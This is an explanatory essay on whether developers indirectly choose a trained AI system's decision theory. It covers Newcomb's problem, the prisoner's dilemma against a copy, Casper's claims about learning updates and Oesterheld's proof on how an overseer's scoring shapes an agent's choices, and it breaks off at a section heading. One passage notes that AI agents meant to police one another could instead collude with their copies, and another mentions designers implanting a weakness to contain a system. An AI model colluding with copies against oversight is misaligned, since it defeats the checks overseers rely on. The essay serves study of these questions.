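# Choosing a Training Process as an Indirect Choice of Decision Theory

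## Decision theories and the settings of a training process

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. A decision theory is a specific rule for determining which available act is best given those beliefs and goals. Rival theories lead to the same choice in nearly all everyday decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella or how much insurance to buy. They can lead to different choices when someone has predicted the agent's choice in advance, or when a copy of the agent is making the same choice elsewhere.

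Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969. The dispute now matters in practice because AI systems also make choices, and they learn how to choose through training. Developers don't write a decision theory into a system that learns its behaviour, but they do decide what training rewards, which situations the system practises on and what procedure alters it afterwards. Some people conclude that developers thereby choose the system's decision theory indirectly. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) says that understanding how training influences a system's decision theory may help people anticipate and avoid dangerous situations. Judging whether developers do indirectly choose a decision theory requires some terms from philosophy and machine learning.

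### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing, and nothing the agent does now can change what is inside.

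To see how the two standard theories divide, write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world that the agent is unsure of (here, whether the opaque box is full), and U(a, s) for how good the outcome is by the agent's own goals. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent does *a*. The act counts as evidence about the world, in the same way that anybody else's act would. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by

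EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · U(a, s)

The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting the act from outside and ignoring whatever would normally have led to it, so the act can still change the probability of its effects but gives no evidence about its causes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that when the act has no influence on the state, P(s | do(a)) equals P(s), the probability the agent gave the state before considering the act.

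The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supposes that the agent trusts the predictor to be right 95 percent of the time and that utility equals money. One-boxing then has an evidential value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing has 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so EDT favors one-boxing. For CDT, let *p* be the probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so CDT favors two-boxing by 1,000 whatever *p* is.

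The predictor doesn't need to be near-perfect, since with these payoffs EDT favours one-boxing whenever its accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. Everitt and colleagues therefore argue that problems with Newcomb's structure are fairly common. Employers guess whether their staff are trustworthy, and parents guess what their children intend, often much better than chance. A Newcomb-like problem is any decision whose outcome depends both on the effects of the agent's choice and on a prediction of that choice or a correlation with it.

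### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

A copy of the agent can take the predictor's place. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way.

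The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Cooperating means giving up a sure thousand, and a prisoner gets the million if and only if the copy cooperates. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis concluded that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. EDT recommends cooperating, because one's own cooperation is excellent evidence that the copy cooperates too. CDT recommends defecting, because the rooms are separate and defecting pays a thousand more whatever the copy does. Lewis sided with CDT. He called defecting "ratting" because he considered it rational, which he admitted was controversial.

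The other player need not be an exact copy. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes two prisoners who each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves eight years. Suppose one prisoner is 80 percent confident that the other will make the same choice she does. Under EDT, her expected sentence is 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent, so EDT recommends silence, even though confessing shortens her sentence whatever the other prisoner does.

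### Who takes one box, and who takes both

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* names Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich, and Caspar Hare with Brian Hedden among those who promote one-boxing. Their main reason is that one-boxers fare better. If an agent's only goal is money, and one-boxers nearly always get a million dollars while two-boxers nearly always get a thousand, it seems perverse to call two-boxing rational.

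The philosophers who built CDT, among them Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms, Lewis and James Joyce, take the other side. They appeal to dominance. The contents of the boxes are already settled, and whatever they are, taking both boxes yields a thousand more. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whether it was full or empty. One-boxers do end up richer, but *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reports the reply that people who fly business class are also richer than those who fly economy, and buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, one-boxers are richer because the predictor offered them better options, and they would have had a thousand more if they had taken both boxes.

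Causal decision theorists have long objected that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can invent a predictor who rewards any silly rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first alphabetically. They deny that Newcomb's predictor is like that, because she responds to the decision she foresees and not to how the agent reaches it. Any agent who predictably takes one box gets the million. That answers the charge of unfairness, but a two-boxer can accept it and still ask why an agent should give up the money in the other box when the contents of both are already fixed.

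Members of each camp also disagree about their reasons. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but reject the causal dominance principle behind the standard argument for it. They appeal instead to a link between rational choice, guidance and the value an act actually has. Leslie (1991) imagined a person with an exact double in the other half of a universe, and held that by throwing a stone the person ensures that the double throws one too. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done.

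EDT also seems to give bad advice in a case described by Everitt and colleagues, in which a parasite causes unpleasant symptoms and makes its hosts fond of cats. If the agent is handed a kitten, petting it would be pleasant and wouldn't give anyone the parasite, but it would be evidence that the agent already has it, so EDT seems to recommend leaving the kitten alone. Defenders reply that the agent can notice the urge to pet before acting on it, and the act then adds no further evidence. Ellery Eells extended this reply to argue that even EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires has already learned what her choice would tell her about the prediction. Critics answer that not every agent has such self-knowledge. Calling one-boxing "the EDT answer" therefore assumes that the agent's choice still gives her new evidence about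 the prediction.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds that there is still no consensus on which theory captures rational behaviour. In surveys, both ordinary people and philosophers are divided.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Both theories so far evaluate a single act at the moment of choice. A policy-level decision theory instead looks for the best overall policy, a plan that covers every situation the agent might meet, and then has the agent do whatever the plan prescribes. With π for a policy, it selects the π with the highest value of

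EU(π) = Σₛ P(s | π) · U(π, s)

or of the same sum with do(π) in place of π.

The difference is clearest when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million has nothing left to infer, so CDT and EDT agents both take the extra thousand. But such agents rarely see the million. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that they average $11,000 when the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, while an agent bound in advance to leave the thousand whenever the second box is full averages $990,010. CDT and EDT agents would both accept such a binding if somebody offered it in time, whereas a policy-level agent acts as if bound even without the offer.

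Theories of this kind still differ, because the best policy depends on whether policies are judged by what they are evidence for or by what they cause. MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two features: how the theory links the agent to the world, and whether it is "updateless", meaning that it evaluates the whole policy without first taking the current observation into account. The verdicts are as follows.

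| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Functional decision theory | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the agent's policy exists before the prediction and causes it. It defects against a copy because the same source code produces both policies, so the agent's policy does not cause the copy's. In functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent asks what would follow if the calculation she is carrying out had a different result. The copy carries out the same calculation, so its choice changes along with hers. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute similar ideas to David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham,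 Wei Dai, Gary Drescher and Wolfgang Spohn. FDT's weakness, as MacDermott and colleagues note, is that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover what depends on a calculation's output in this sense.

### Objective, environment and optimizer

"Policy" is also a standard term in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving scores. There it means a mapping from each situation to the probability of taking each action.

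Suppose a simulated cart carries parcels and must turn left or right at a fork. The left corridor gets a parcel delivered on time in 80 percent of trips, and the right corridor in 30 percent. The cart's whole policy is one number, the probability *p* of turning left, which starts at 0.5. The objective is the score that training raises, here one point for a parcel delivered on time and none for a late one. The environment is everything the cart encounters in training, here the fork and the two corridors with their odds. The optimizer is the procedure that changes the cart in response to its scores. A simple optimizer makes a turn more likely each time it earns a point.

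To keep *p* between 0 and 1, the programmer stores a number θ and sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After a trip with score *r*, the optimizer adds α·r·(1 − p) to θ if the cart went left and subtracts α·r·p if it went right, where α is a small step size. Averaged over the corridors' odds, the change per trip is

α · p(1 − p) · (0.8 − 0.3)

This is positive for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, so the cart drifts towards always turning left.

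Changing the objective, the environment or the optimizer alone can change that result. If people walk in the left corridor and the developer deducts 0.6 points for every trip through it, left earns 0.2 points on average against 0.3 for right, and the cart drifts toward the right corridor instead. If the developer keeps the original score but trains the cart only at night, when the left corridor is locked, the cart also learns to go right. A different optimizer might try each corridor once and from then on pick the one with the better average so far. In 6 percent of runs, the first left trip is late and the first right trip is on time, and the cart then turns right forever because the average for the right corridor can never fall back to zero. A training process is therefore the objective, environment and optimizer together, and in this example it led the cart to favor a corridor although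 the developer never specified one and the cart never calculated an expected utility.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is produced by the same scheme on a much larger scale. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine its policy, which assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one) given the text so far. In pretraining, the environment is a vast body of text, the objective is to give high probability to the token that actually comes next, and the optimizer shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. Developers then fine-tune the model, with much the same objective, on a much smaller collection of example exchanges that show the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, an overseer (the person or program that assigns the reward) scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring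 answers more likely. For code or mathematics, the overseer may be a program that checks whether the answer works. Developers often repeat or mix these stages.

### Copies, inspection and decision dispositions

People seldom meet an exact copy of themselves or a predictor who can read their minds. MacDermott and colleagues observe that software is different because others can duplicate and inspect its code or weights. A company may run one set of weights in thousands of conversations at once, and two of those instances may end up negotiating with each other. Anyone who holds the weights can also predict the model's behavior very easily by giving a copy the same problem beforehand. Two copies given the same input may still respond differently, because language models usually pick their words at random from the probabilities they compute.

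It is much harder to establish whether a system internally follows CDT, EDT or some other theory than to establish what it does. The useful notion is therefore a decision disposition, meaning how a system or person tends to choose in Newcomb-like problems, whatever mechanism produces the choice. For a trained system, it is the part of the policy that covers such problems. A simple program with two stored numbers can have a decision disposition, and so can a language model trained on many philosophy texts. The definition also suits Newcomb-like problems because a predictor of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe fills the box according to what she predicts the agent will do, and the agent's reasons matter only so far as they help her predict it.

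Behaviour in one problem does not identify a decision theory. Taking one box in Newcomb's original problem fits every row of the table except CDT. Adding the transparent version and the copy case distinguishes most of the remaining theories, but even all three cases do not distinguish updateless EDT from FDT. Choices also depend on beliefs and goals, so these must be held fixed when inferring a theory from behaviour. A follower of EDT who thinks the predictor is a fraud will take both boxes, and a follower of CDT who cares enough about her copy's winnings will cooperate with it. In his formal definitions, Sjölander gives each agent one variable for the decision theory it follows and another for its model of the world, and the agent's choice depends on both. A system may also fit no theory, one-boxing under one wording of the problem and two-boxing under another.

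An agent can have a disposition without the acts it leads to being rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes her forecast, but that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose.

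## The argument that developers still choose, and what choosing requires

The claim that developers indirectly choose a trained system's decision theory comes at the end of a short exchange. Numbering the steps of that exchange makes them easier to check.

1. The people who design an AI system can pick the decision theory it follows.
2. Objection: a system that learns its behaviour has no slot where anyone enters a decision theory, so there is nothing to pick.
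3. Reply: the system's decision disposition depends on its objective, environment and optimizer, and people select those.
4. So developers still choose the system's decision theory, one step removed.

Most of the difficulty is in getting from step 3 to step 4, because "choose" has several meanings and step 3 supports only some of them. The earlier steps also need some qualification.

### Picking a decision theory by design

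Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) states step 1 plainly. Bostrom lists four things that a project to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) must settle: the system's goals, its decision theory, how it forms beliefs, and whether humans review its plans before it acts. He thinks the project should be able to explain and justify each choice. The decision theory might determine whether the system is open to extortion. Bostrom is somewhat more hopeful about specifying a decision theory directly than about specifying final goals, but he still sees a substantial risk of error. A system could switch theories later, but if it starts with a bad enough one, it may see no reason to switch, or see the reason too late. An agent that gives in to blackmail would benefit from becoming one that refuses, but it is too late to switch once the agent has received a threat it believes.

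Bostrom therefore considers specifying the theory indirectly, as whichever one people would have wanted the AI to use if they had thought about it long and hard. But the AI would need an interim theory to make decisions before it found out which theory that was, and under the interim theory it might do something irreversible, such as rewriting itself to use a flawed one. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Paul Christiano is more optimistic about delegating the question. He would build an AI that takes whichever action he would judge best after an idealized process of reflection, so that the reflection settles how to evaluate actions. Both proposals are for people who know that the question exists and deliberately delegate it, but the developer in step 4 may never have asked it.

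Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for something like step 1 with more ordinary systems in mind. Suppose two self-driving cars of the same make meet on the road, and each can drive aggressively or defensively. This is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, with defensive driving as cooperation, so a car that follows CDT drives aggressively. But the company that writes the software changes both cars at once, so even by causal reasoning it should make them both defensive. Conitzer says that whoever designs the algorithm has a strong form of commitment power under any of the usual decision theories, and might as well use it.

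It may be better, though, to think of the designer as choosing a combination of beliefs, memory and decision theory. Conitzer imagines a car whose automatic system takes over only in dangerous moments and keeps no record of them. Half the drivers are careful and get into one such moment, and the other half are careless and get into two. When the system takes over, how likely is it that the driver is careful? One answer is a half, because every car was going to have at least one takeover, so a takeover gives the system no new information. Another is a third, because careful drivers account for only one takeover in three. Philosophers disagree about which is right. Conitzer reports a proof by Briggs that, in a certain class of cases, no set of bets can guarantee a loss for an agent who answers "a third" and follows CDT, or for one who answers "a half" and follows EDT. (In a slightly broader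 class, Conitzer found a set that does guarantee a loss for an agent following EDT.) If the designer is choosing a combination, the same decision theory can work well in one and badly in another.

### The missing slot

Step 2 is true of the parcel cart, which has no rule for ranking acts, and of a language model, which has no weight that sets it to CDT or EDT. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) writes that there is no inherent reason to expect an advanced AI to use a single coherent decision theory everywhere. Christiano likewise thinks superintelligent systems are unlikely to simply compute an expected utility for each possible action and take the best.

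The objection shows that a trained system has no slot where a developer can directly enter a decision theory, but it doesn't show how much the developer's other decisions influence the way the system chooses. The cart has no slot for "go left" either, and it went left because of what the developer rewarded. On coherence, Casper points out that if a system acts consistently with a theory in one domain, people can model it by that theory there, even if it acts differently in other domains.

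### The reply in print

Casper also comes closest to stating step 3 outright. He says that the type of decision theory a reinforcement learning agent learns "will depend on how it makes learning updates". Suppose a system repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor who foresees its choices almost perfectly. If it learns only from what it actually receives, it learns to one-box, because one-boxing brings in about a million each time and two-boxing about a thousand. But suppose it also learns from what the other choice would have paid with the same boxes. When it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, two-boxing would have paid $1,001,000. When it two-boxes and gets $1,000, one-boxing would have paid nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each comparison, so the system learns to two-box. Casper concludes that learning from actual results alone pushes a system towards EDT, while adding counterfactual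 results pushes it towards CDT.

His second claim is about which rewards an update counts. Standard methods credit an act only with the rewards that come after it, and he argues that this produces agents that take the extra thousand when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. He thinks that crediting each act with the whole episode's rewards, including earlier ones, would produce a more updateless agent. This is shakier, because earlier rewards add noise to the update without changing its average direction unless something links them to the particular act the system then samples.

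Other work partly supports step 3. MacDermott and colleagues assume that design and training influence a system's decision theory. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, separates the question of which decision theory people want an AI to follow from how to get it to follow one, and says that the second question has had less attention. He proves that how an overseer scores acts can determine which theory the agent's behaviour matches. However, he assumes that the agent already follows CDT or EDT and does not address how it learned to do so. He also leaves to future research which theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms. Together, Casper and Oesterheld make it plausible that the settings matter in simple, idealised cases, but neither shows how much they matter in a large system.

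Step 3's claim that people select the settings is also slightly overstated. A small company may start from a language model that another firm pretrained on text by millions of writers, and use its software library's default optimizer. Someone could have acted differently at each point, but it wasn't always the same person, and perhaps none of them could have changed the result alone.

### Three meanings of "choose"

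Suppose step 3 is true. In one sense, a developer chooses a system's disposition as long as different settings would have led to a different one. To test this, a researcher would train systems that differ in only one setting, then give them Newcomb-like problems while holding their beliefs and goals fixed. She would need several runs of each version, because runs with the same settings can differ through their random starting weights and the order of their examples. Comparing products from different companies wouldn't work, since they differ in too many ways at once. One well-established difference between versions would be enough to show that a developer can choose a disposition in this sense.

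Control is harder to show than influence. Someone who pushes a roulette wheel harder changes where the ball lands, but she can't make it land on red. A developer controls a system's disposition only if she can say in advance which disposition she wants, select settings to produce it, and usually get it. She has to succeed with more than one target, since a developer who only ever gets two-boxers might have gotten them whatever settings she chose. The system also has to keep the disposition when the wording of the problem changes.

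The third meaning is intention. A developer chooses a disposition in this sense if she selected those settings in order to get it. Testing the finished system can't show whether she did. The evidence would be in design documents, the alternatives she rejected and, above all, what she did when a test gave a result she didn't want. If she retrained the system because it two-boxed, she was aiming for a different disposition. A team might also intend to build a one-boxer but release a two-boxer. Casper discusses designers deliberately implanting a weakness in a system's decision-making so that they can contain the system if they need to.

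Step 4 follows from step 3 if "choose" means "make a difference" and the developer had other settings available that would have changed the disposition. It doesn't follow if "choose" means "control", because step 3 could be true even if the settings worked like the roulette push. It clearly doesn't follow if "choose" means "intend", because step 3 isn't about anyone's intentions.

### Developers who never considered the question

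An engineer who has never heard of Newcomb's problem might find that her system learns slowly, and so have it learn from imagined alternatives as well as from what happened. If Casper is right, she has made it more likely to two-box, which raises the question of whether she chose CDT.

The engineer chose a training method that favours CDT, but people who choose a thing don't choose everything that is true of it. Someone who buys the cheapest printer in the shop and finds at home that it is loud did choose a loud printer, but it would be odd to say that she chose the noise. Similarly, the engineer affected the system's disposition, and she may even have had the power to control it, but she didn't use that power because she didn't know about it. Saying without qualification that she chose a decision theory is misleading, because it implies that she considered the question and decided it.

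A developer could also easily remain unaware of which decision theory her system resembles, because rival theories so seldom lead to different choices that the system's usual test scores may look the same. Conitzer remarks that the vast majority of economists and game theorists subscribe to CDT, often unknowingly. An engineer with that background could write causal assumptions into a reward without recognizing them as assumptions.

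The answer changes if she finds out. Suppose a colleague's test shows that the system defects against copies of itself, and she releases it unchanged because she has a deadline. She still didn't aim at defection, but she has knowingly accepted it, which is more than making a difference and less than intending. (Whether she deserves blame is another matter, and may depend on whether she ought to have looked.)

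Developers can also depend on a disposition that they never chose in any sense. MacDermott and colleagues mention proposals to keep AI systems honest by having several agents police one another. These proposals depend on the agents defecting against each other, but agents that cooperate with their copies could collude instead. Anyone who builds such an arrangement is assuming that the agents are disposed to defect, even if she has never stated it.

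### Whether there is a neutral option

Those who defend step 4 can answer that the engineer could not avoid the question, because every training process yields some disposition and leaving the matter alone means accepting whatever comes out. Bostrom similarly says that programmers who find themselves in charge of a superintelligence that could determine humanity's future can't completely escape responsibility, because anything they do, including abandoning the project, has enormous consequences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which is about how AI systems shape their users' preferences, likewise concludes that systems which structure interaction are never neutral. That is at most an analogy, since influencing what people want is quite different from settling how a machine responds to predictors.

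For trained systems the claim is nearly true by definition. A policy covers every situation the system can face, so any system that can face a Newcomb-like problem has a disposition towards it. If a warehouse manager starts stocking the corridors according to where she predicts the parcel cart will turn, the cart faces such a problem, and its disposition is to turn left regardless.

A developer can't avoid this choice by making the system flip a coin, because flipping a coin has its own consequences and is no more neutral than cooperating or defecting. If two copies in the million-dollar prisoner's dilemma each independently flip a fair coin to decide whether to cooperate, the four possible outcomes are equally likely. A copy receives $1,000,000, $1,000, $1,001,000 or nothing, which averages $500,500. That is exactly halfway between what each copy gets if both always cooperate and what each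 gets if both always defect.

Handing the decision to a human comes closer to neutrality, because the developer then leaves the decision theory to the human, at least when the system recognises that it should ask. But a predictor can also predict the human, and the developer still has to decide which cases to hand over. Bostrom suggests that, until something better is ready, a system could use a deliberately simple decision theory that ignores exotic considerations. That isn't neutral either, because others can still predict the choices of a system that ignores predictions.

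So a developer who trains a system capable of meeting such problems can't avoid giving it some disposition. But that disposition need not match any decision theory. A system that decides by flipping a coin, for example, has a disposition but follows neither CDT nor EDT. More importantly, it doesn't follow that the developer's choice of training process makes any difference. If every available method produced two-boxers, she would have no neutral option, but she would also have no influence over the outcome. The argument therefore needs a measure of how much the disposition varies with the method she chooses.

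### Causal specificity as a measure of control

Philosophers of biology have worked on a similar problem, because many things affect an organism, some much more finely than others. In a 2010 paper on causation in biology, James Woodward used the example of a radio. The on/off switch affects what comes out of the speaker, but the tuning dial determines which of many programmes it is. The dial has more causal specificity, meaning that its position determines the effect more finely.

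Paul Griffiths and colleagues turned this into a number in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015). They take the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting values of the effect, that is, how much uncertainty about the effect disappears once one knows how somebody set the cause. For a training recipe *r* (one complete set of objective, environment and optimizer) and a resulting disposition *d*, this is

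I(R; D) = Σᵣ P(r) Σ_d P(d | do(r)) · log₂ [P(d | do(r)) / P(d)]

measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The do(r) matters because teams that favour a certain recipe might also favour certain data or tests, and a plain correlation would mix these influences together.

Here is an invented example. A developer has two recipes and is equally likely to use either. Recipe A yields a one-boxer in 90 percent of runs and recipe B in 10 percent, and all the other runs yield two-boxers. Before anyone knows the recipe, the chance of a one-boxer is 50 percent, so the uncertainty is one full bit. Once the recipe is known, what remains is

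−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the choice of recipe carries about 0.53 bits about the result. If the recipes yield one-boxers in 60 and 40 percent of runs instead, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.97 bits, and the choice carries only about 0.03. In both versions the developer makes a difference. But if she wants a one-boxer and picks the better recipe, she gets one nine times in ten in the first version and six times in ten in the second, when a coin toss between the recipes would have given her five.

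Being able to predict the result doesn't mean she can control it. If both recipes produced one-boxers in 90 percent of runs, her forecasts would usually be right, but her choice between the recipes would carry zero bits. The measure also doesn't depend on what she knows. It is still 0.53 bits if she has the recipes mixed up, in which case she will use B and get the one-boxer she wants one time in ten. A high number therefore shows that control is possible, but she still has to know which recipe does what.

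The result also depends on how often people use each recipe. Suppose 99 teams in 100 use recipe A. With the original 90 and 10 percent, the recipe then carries only about 0.02 bits, because it rarely varies. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish between a cause's potential influence, which they calculate by treating all its settings as equally likely, and its actual influence in a given population. Potential influence is relevant to what a developer could do, and actual influence to why existing systems differ.

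Whether a system one-boxes or two-boxes is also a coarse description of how it decides. Suppose a researcher records what it does in Newcomb's problem, in the transparent version, and in a game against a copy of itself. With two possible choices in each, there are eight possible patterns. Specifying one of them takes three bits, and a choice between two training recipes provides at most one. To be able to produce any pattern she wanted, a developer would need at least eight recipes, each reliably producing a different one.

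A developer can improve her odds of getting the decision theory she wants, without a better training recipe, by training several systems, testing them, and discarding those that fail. If a recipe yields one-boxers in 60 percent of runs, three independent runs give a 94 percent chance of at least one. With a 10 percent recipe, she would need 22 runs to reach 90 percent. This works only if her test can tell a one-boxer from a two-boxer and she can discard finished systems.

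## The objective: who scores an act, and on what information

The objective is the only part of the three-part training process for which someone has proved whose decision theory shows up in the agent's behaviour. Oesterheld proved this in 2019 for an agent that tries to get the highest score it can from an overseer. Two decision theories may be involved, because the agent has to work out which act will score best and the overseer has to work out what score an act deserves. These theories can conflict, for example when a causal decision theorist scores an agent that follows EDT. Oesterheld found that the agent's theory prevails if the overseer sees how things turned out before she scores, and that the overseer's theory prevails if she sees only the act.

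### Agents that seek approval

Oesterheld calls such agents approval-directed, a term from Paul Christiano, who proposed building them in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available act if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the act with the highest expected rating. In chess it makes the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the moves that win. (Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he can have hours for each move, with computers and assistants to help him, and his opinion could be much better than his own play.)

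Christiano claims that Arthur has an advantage over a machine with a fixed goal. Such a machine might never repair a bad decision theory, whereas Arthur would handle a strange case in whatever way Hugh approved of when it came up. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano adds that this approach doesn't commit anyone to a particular formulation of decision theory. That may be true of Arthur's designers, but Hugh still has to rate one-boxing above or below two-boxing, which requires some way of weighing the acts.

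Oesterheld intends his model to cover reinforcement learning too, with the reward function in the overseer's place. He also mentions elections, where voters often reward or punish politicians for what happened during their time in office.

### Two ways to score and two ways to seek a score

In the model, A is the agent's act and H is the history of its world, including parts that the act can change and parts that helped cause it. In Newcomb's problem, H includes what the predictor noticed about the agent, what the predictor put in the opaque box and how much money the agent took. O is what the overseer observes of that history, and R is the reward. U measures how good the history is according to the system designer's preferences. The overseer always sees the act, and Oesterheld assumes that the overseer also knows everything the agent knows.

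The reward is her estimate of U. She can compute it as an ordinary conditional expectation,

r = E[U | a, o]

or with Pearl's do-operator,

r = E[U | do(a), o]

Oesterheld says the overseer uses EDT if she scores by the first formula and CDT if she scores by the second. The agent can likewise rank acts by E[R | a], following EDT, or by E[R | do(a)], following CDT. Either way it maximises R, not U, so money matters to it only if money affects its score.

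(Oesterheld also lets the overseer have private information about how to score. If that information is independent of the act, it averages out, and the formulas here omit it.)

### When the overseer sees the outcome

Suppose the overseer counts the agent's money before she scores. Once she knows the amount, knowing the act doesn't change her estimate of U, whether she treats the act as evidence or as an intervention:

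E[U | a, o] = E[U | do(a), o] = E[U | o]

Both kinds of overseer therefore give the same reward, and it no longer matters which theory she holds. It still matters which theory the agent follows. An agent that follows EDT averages the reward over everything the overseer might observe, weighting each observation by its probability given the act:

E[R | a] = Σₒ P(o | a) · E[U | a, o] = E[U | a]

The last step uses the law of total expectation: the average of the estimates a person might hold after learning more equals the estimate she holds now. An agent that follows CDT takes the same average with interventional probabilities:

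E[R | do(a)] = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) · E[U | do(a), o] = E[U | do(a)]

The law still applies, because probabilities under do(a) are ordinary probabilities. So no matter who scores the acts, the first agent ranks them as EDT would for the designer's goals, and the second ranks them as CDT would.

The overseer has to see enough of the outcome that her own decision theory doesn't affect the score. Suppose she sees whether the agent took the transparent box's $1,000 but never learns what was in the opaque box. She knows everything the agent's choice caused, but she still has to estimate whether the agent got the million. An overseer who uses EDT will base that estimate partly on the act, while one who uses CDT won't, so her theory affects the score again.

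### When the overseer sees only the act

Now suppose the winnings go straight into an investment that the overseer never inspects. She has no observation to go on, so her score depends on the act alone. Call it r(a). It equals E[U | a] if she uses EDT and E[U | do(a)] if she uses CDT. For the agent,

E[R | a] = E[R | do(a)] = r(a)

The two expectations agree because the act influences the reward through the overseer who sees it, and no hidden common cause links the act and the reward. The act may be evidence about what is in the box, but the contents of the box can't affect the reward. Both kinds of agent therefore choose the act with the highest r(a), and the overseer's decision theory determines which act that is.

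Oesterheld's eight cases fit in four rows. The last two columns give the theory that the agent's choices match.

| Agent follows | Overseer uses | Overseer sees the outcome | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | CDT | CDT |
| CDT | EDT | CDT | EDT |
| EDT | CDT | EDT | CDT |
| EDT | EDT | EDT | EDT |

### Scoring Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the boxes hold the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, and utility equals money. An overseer who counts the winnings gives a one-boxer 1,000,000 points or none, and a two-boxer 1,001,000 or 1,000. An EDT agent expects 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 points from one-boxing and 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 from two-boxing, so it takes one box. A CDT agent takes both boxes for the extra 1,000 points.

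If the overseer sees only the act and uses EDT, she does the first calculation herself and awards 900,000 points for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Even an agent that follows CDT will then one-box, because doing so causes a reward that is 799,000 points higher. If she uses CDT, she awards 1,000 points more for two-boxing, and even an agent that follows EDT takes both boxes. Two-boxing is still evidence that the opaque box is empty, but that doesn't lower the agent's score.

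Scoring by CDT requires the overseer to award scores she doesn't believe, as Oesterheld points out. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what to choose, but they agree about what to believe once the choice is made. Suppose the overseer thought the opaque box was as likely to be full as empty, and then sees the agent take both boxes. She now expects it to have won about $101,000. But to make the agent choose as CDT recommends, she has to award 501,000 points. If she awards her honest estimates instead, the agent will one-box, which she considers a mistake.

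The question a grader has to answer could therefore matter more than her own view of decision theory. A convinced two-boxer's answers will favour one-boxing if she has to estimate how much the agent probably won, and two-boxing if she has to judge which choice was better.

Some ways of scoring fall outside the proof because they don't estimate U. An overseer could give a point for one-boxing, whatever its consequences. Or she could look inside both boxes afterwards and give a point if the agent chose the option that paid more given those contents. Two-boxing always pays more once the contents are fixed, so it always earns the point. Even an agent that follows EDT would take both boxes under this rule, although the overseer saw the outcome.

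Christiano describes a similar fault on Arbital. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the act that is actually best and 0 to the others, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99 percent likely to be the best act and a collapse would score 0, the same as needless caution. Christiano suggests two remedies. Hugh can give the highest score to the act that was best given what Arthur knew, or he can make the scores reflect how good or bad each outcome is, which makes the score an estimate of U again.

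### An overseer who checks some outcomes

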